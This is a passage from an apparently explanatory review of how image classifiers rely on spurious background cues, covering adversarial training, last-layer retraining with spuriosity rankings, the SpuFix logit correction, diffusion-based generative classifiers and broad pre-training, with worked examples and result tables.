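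$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

The brackets $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ mean the weighted sum, and $p$ sets how we measure the size of the change. The attack therefore acts like a penalty on large weights.

If a core input and a spurious input both equal $Y$ in training, the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ give the same predictions. For $p = 2$, which limits the total change, the weights have norms of 1 and 0.71, so the model that also uses the spurious input is harder to attack. For $p = \infty$, which limits the change to each input separately, both norms are 1, so using the spurious input gives no advantage unless that input has a larger scale. For example, if it equals $3Y$, the weights $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$ predict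 equally well with a norm of 0.33.

Experiments with twenty adversarially trained ResNets are consistent with this. Moayeri and colleagues tested them on images in which Xiao and colleagues had pasted an object onto a background from its own class or a random class. When the backgrounds became random, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 percent of its accuracy, while one trained against the strongest attack with $p = 2$ lost 18.9 percent. Nine of the ten networks trained with $p = 2$ had a larger drop than ordinary ones, compared with five of the ten trained with $p = \infty$.

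The same researchers planted a shared colour cue in CIFAR-10 by making most images of five classes slightly redder and most images of the other five slightly greener. When the cue was still present at test time, networks withstood attacks better if colour and class were more strongly correlated. The researchers did not test what happens when the colours are swapped between the two groups, so the experiment shows why a network might keep a shared cue but not how many errors the cue would cause.

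### Retraining the last layer

A network may detect wings and still give too much weight to the sky. In that case, one can refit only its last layer on selected images.

*Spuriosity Rankings* provides a way to select them. People first judge which of a network's units respond to spurious cues for each class. The spuriosity of an image $x$ of class $c$ is then the average

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

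where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious units for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the response of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of its response within the class. Otters in water get high values and otters on land low ones. All 89 ImageNet models in the comparison were less accurate on the low-ranking images, by 10 to 30 points.

The researchers retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranking images of each of 357 classes. The accuracy gap between high-ranking and low-ranking images shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. The size of the final gap is partly a result of the design, because they stopped training once the gap fell below 5 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the choice of images caused the reduction.

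This gap compares otters with and without their usual background. It doesn't measure how often an otter is misclassified as another class because of that class's background. The gradient formula for the logits shows why the two can differ. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight that connects a sea unit to "ship" is $x_{\text{sea}}\,(p_{\text{ship}} - 1)$ for a ship and $x_{\text{sea}}\,p_{\text{ship}}$ for anything else. If every ship in the retraining set were in dry dock and no other image showed the sea, $x_{\text{sea}}$ would be 0 throughout and the weight wouldn't change. A few images of planes over the sea would reduce the weight, but selecting images that lack their own class's cue doesn't guarantee that the set includes such planes.

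Some classes show the reverse pattern. Models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on "car wheel" pictures with the most prominent car bodies than on those with the least. The car body is spurious for "car wheel" but core for the car classes, and almost 64 percent of the spurious features in the study were core for some other class. In such pictures the "car" logit is higher, and lowering the weight of the spurious feature in the "car wheel" logit would not change that. Many of these pictures show several objects or have doubtful labels, so the errors may also come from giving each picture only one label.

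### Cutting the cue out of the logit

SpuFix, from the search through ImageNet by Neuhaus and colleagues, needs no retraining at all. Their method had split the logit $f_k(x)$ of each class into contributions $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ from separate components, and people had marked some components as spurious. SpuFix subtracts those contributions when they are positive:

$$\hat f_k(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{\text{spurious } l} \max\big(0,\ \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\big)$$

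Here $\hat f_k(x)$ is the corrected logit, and the sum covers only the components of class $k$ that people marked as spurious.

In the earlier example, a bird added 4 to the "hummingbird" logit and a feeder added 3. The feeder component contributed 2.4 with a feeder and −0.6 without one. Suppose a third picture shows a bee on a feeder and its "bee" logit is 2.

| Picture | "Hummingbird" logit before | After SpuFix |
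|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Hummingbird without a feeder | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Bee on a feeder | 3.0 | 0.6 |

With these two classes alone, the probability of "hummingbird" for the bee picture falls from 0.73 to 0.20, and the classifier's prediction becomes "bee". Both hummingbird pictures keep high logits.

The adversarially trained network used for the search gained the most from SpuFix. Its average AUC on Spurious ImageNet, which contains pictures of the cue without the object, rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. Some of the correct answers it lost had relied on spurious cues, such as "puck" for pictures in which no puck was visible.

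To reduce another model's reliance on spurious cues, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its last layer that varies most closely with each spurious component of the original network. The gains are smaller than for the original network. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the AUC of a ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and that of VOLO-D5 from 0.882 to 0.907, with no loss of accuracy.

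SpuFix acts on cues that can trigger a class by themselves, because the search kept only such components. The search would probably have excluded a white background that supports four classes equally. In principle, one could subtract the background's contribution from all four logits, the change that corrected the faint dog in the opening table.

Reducing a model's reliance on a cue too much can also cause errors. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reduces the influence of a spurious feature in a trained network by an adjustable amount. Beyond a certain point, worst-group accuracy began to fall because a different group, which still depended on the feature, had become the worst.

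### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class given the picture. A generative classifier estimates how probable the picture would be for each class and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

Li and colleagues classify pictures with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures of a given class. They add noise to a picture many times, have the model predict the noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest average error. For a plane over the sea, the model might predict the noise in the water better under "ship" and the noise around the plane better under "plane". With invented errors of 0.8 for the water and 1.6 for the plane under "ship", and 1.0 and 1.1 under "plane", the totals are 2.4 and 2.1, so the method chooses "plane".

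A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so its loss on a picture of a ship at sea doesn't level off once it has learned the water. The researchers tested this by measuring gradients on a dataset of online comments. The gradient from the majority examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier, but for the generative one it stayed about as large as the gradient from the minority examples.

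| Dataset | What the figure measures | Ordinary training | Best of three reweighting methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst region, later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

All models started from random weights and had no labels for the cue. The generative models had 395 million weights, against 26 million for a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the generative models beat simple class balancing by only half a point, and their accuracy on ordinary test images was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

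In a simplified problem with one core and one spurious input, the generative method's advantage depended on how consistent the core feature was. When the feature's values had a standard deviation of 0.15 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the generative method ignored the spurious input after as few as 16 examples. At a standard deviation of 0.6, it did worse than the ordinary method on both ID and OOD data. The faint objects in high-score images may be closer to the second case, and if so, a generative classifier would help little with them. Li and colleagues also say that classifying an image with diffusion models takes an impractical amount of computation, because the model must process several noisy copies of the image for every class.

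### Broad pre-training

Pre-training on a larger dataset requires many images but no knowledge of the spurious cues. It can reduce errors from class-specific cues by giving a cue its own class. ImageNet-21k, for example, has classes for flags and bird feeders, and pre-training on it raised scores on Spurious ImageNet. Pre-training can also improve core features, because the network sees, for example, more planes from more angles. The two effects occur together, and accuracy alone does not separate them.

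SpuFix gives a rough check on whether pre-training removes the spurious cues found in a small network. If it had removed them, subtracting their contributions should change nothing. The subtraction instead raised the AUC of a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k from 0.917 to 0.925, and that of EVA, a very large model trained on a broad mixture of images, from 0.919 to 0.925. The cues were therefore still present in these models, though weaker. The correction made no difference for models that kept all 21,000 classes.

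*Spuriosity Rankings* also concludes that the training data matter more than the training method. The size of the gap for each class was similar across its 89 models, with an average correlation of 0.69. CLIP models, which were trained on far more data, were the exception. They did better on images without the usual cues than their overall accuracy would predict.

More recent work found no model free of such cues. The 2026 study by Bersch and colleagues found that every model did worse on distant backgrounds. The 2025 search by Augustin and colleagues found some familiar errors, such as reporting a cello when shown sheet music, and some that look new, such as reporting a leopard when shown beads. These studies show that cues persist in broadly trained models, but they don't show that new cues replaced old ones, because neither compared the cues of one network before and after pre-training.

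### Does the kind of cue decide the remedy?

SpuFix provides the clearest support for reducing the weight a classifier gives to a rival class's cue. It removes only the cue's contribution, leaves the network's features unchanged, and makes the classifier less likely to label an image of a feeder as a hummingbird. Last-layer retraining supports the related point that networks often have usable core features but give them too little weight. However, its measurements concern missing cues, so they provide little evidence about misleading ones.

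The CIFAR-10S experiment complicates the rule, because the same line on the same number of images caused few errors or many, depending on how easy the objects were to recognise. If the network had learned core features better, fewer images would have been hard to classify and it would have relied less on the line. Helping a network learn core features better is therefore another way to reduce the weight it gives to a rival class's cue.

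There is little direct evidence on what reduces errors from shared cues. Cutout's large gain on CIFAR-10.1 fits the idea that these errors need better core features, since most of the additional errors there are on high-score images, but nobody broke the gain down by score. The many-to-many versions of Spawrious are evidence against that idea. On the hard version, CausIRL was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary training on the same pictures, so the gain didn't require clearer views of the dogs, although the method may have changed the core features as well as the use of the background.

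The results for large learning rates, generative classifiers and pre-training do not test the rule. Each method changes both the core features and the weight of the cue, and the experiments did not compare class-specific cues with shared ones. The adversarial training results show only that fixing one weakness can worsen another. A direct test would place the same faint objects on white, sea and neutral backgrounds, then apply a correction like SpuFix to one copy of a network and train another copy on more pictures of faint objects. If the rule is right, the correction should help mainly on sea backgrounds, and the extra pictures mainly on white ones. According to the opening table, the correction would help on both, except where the network does not detect the object at all.
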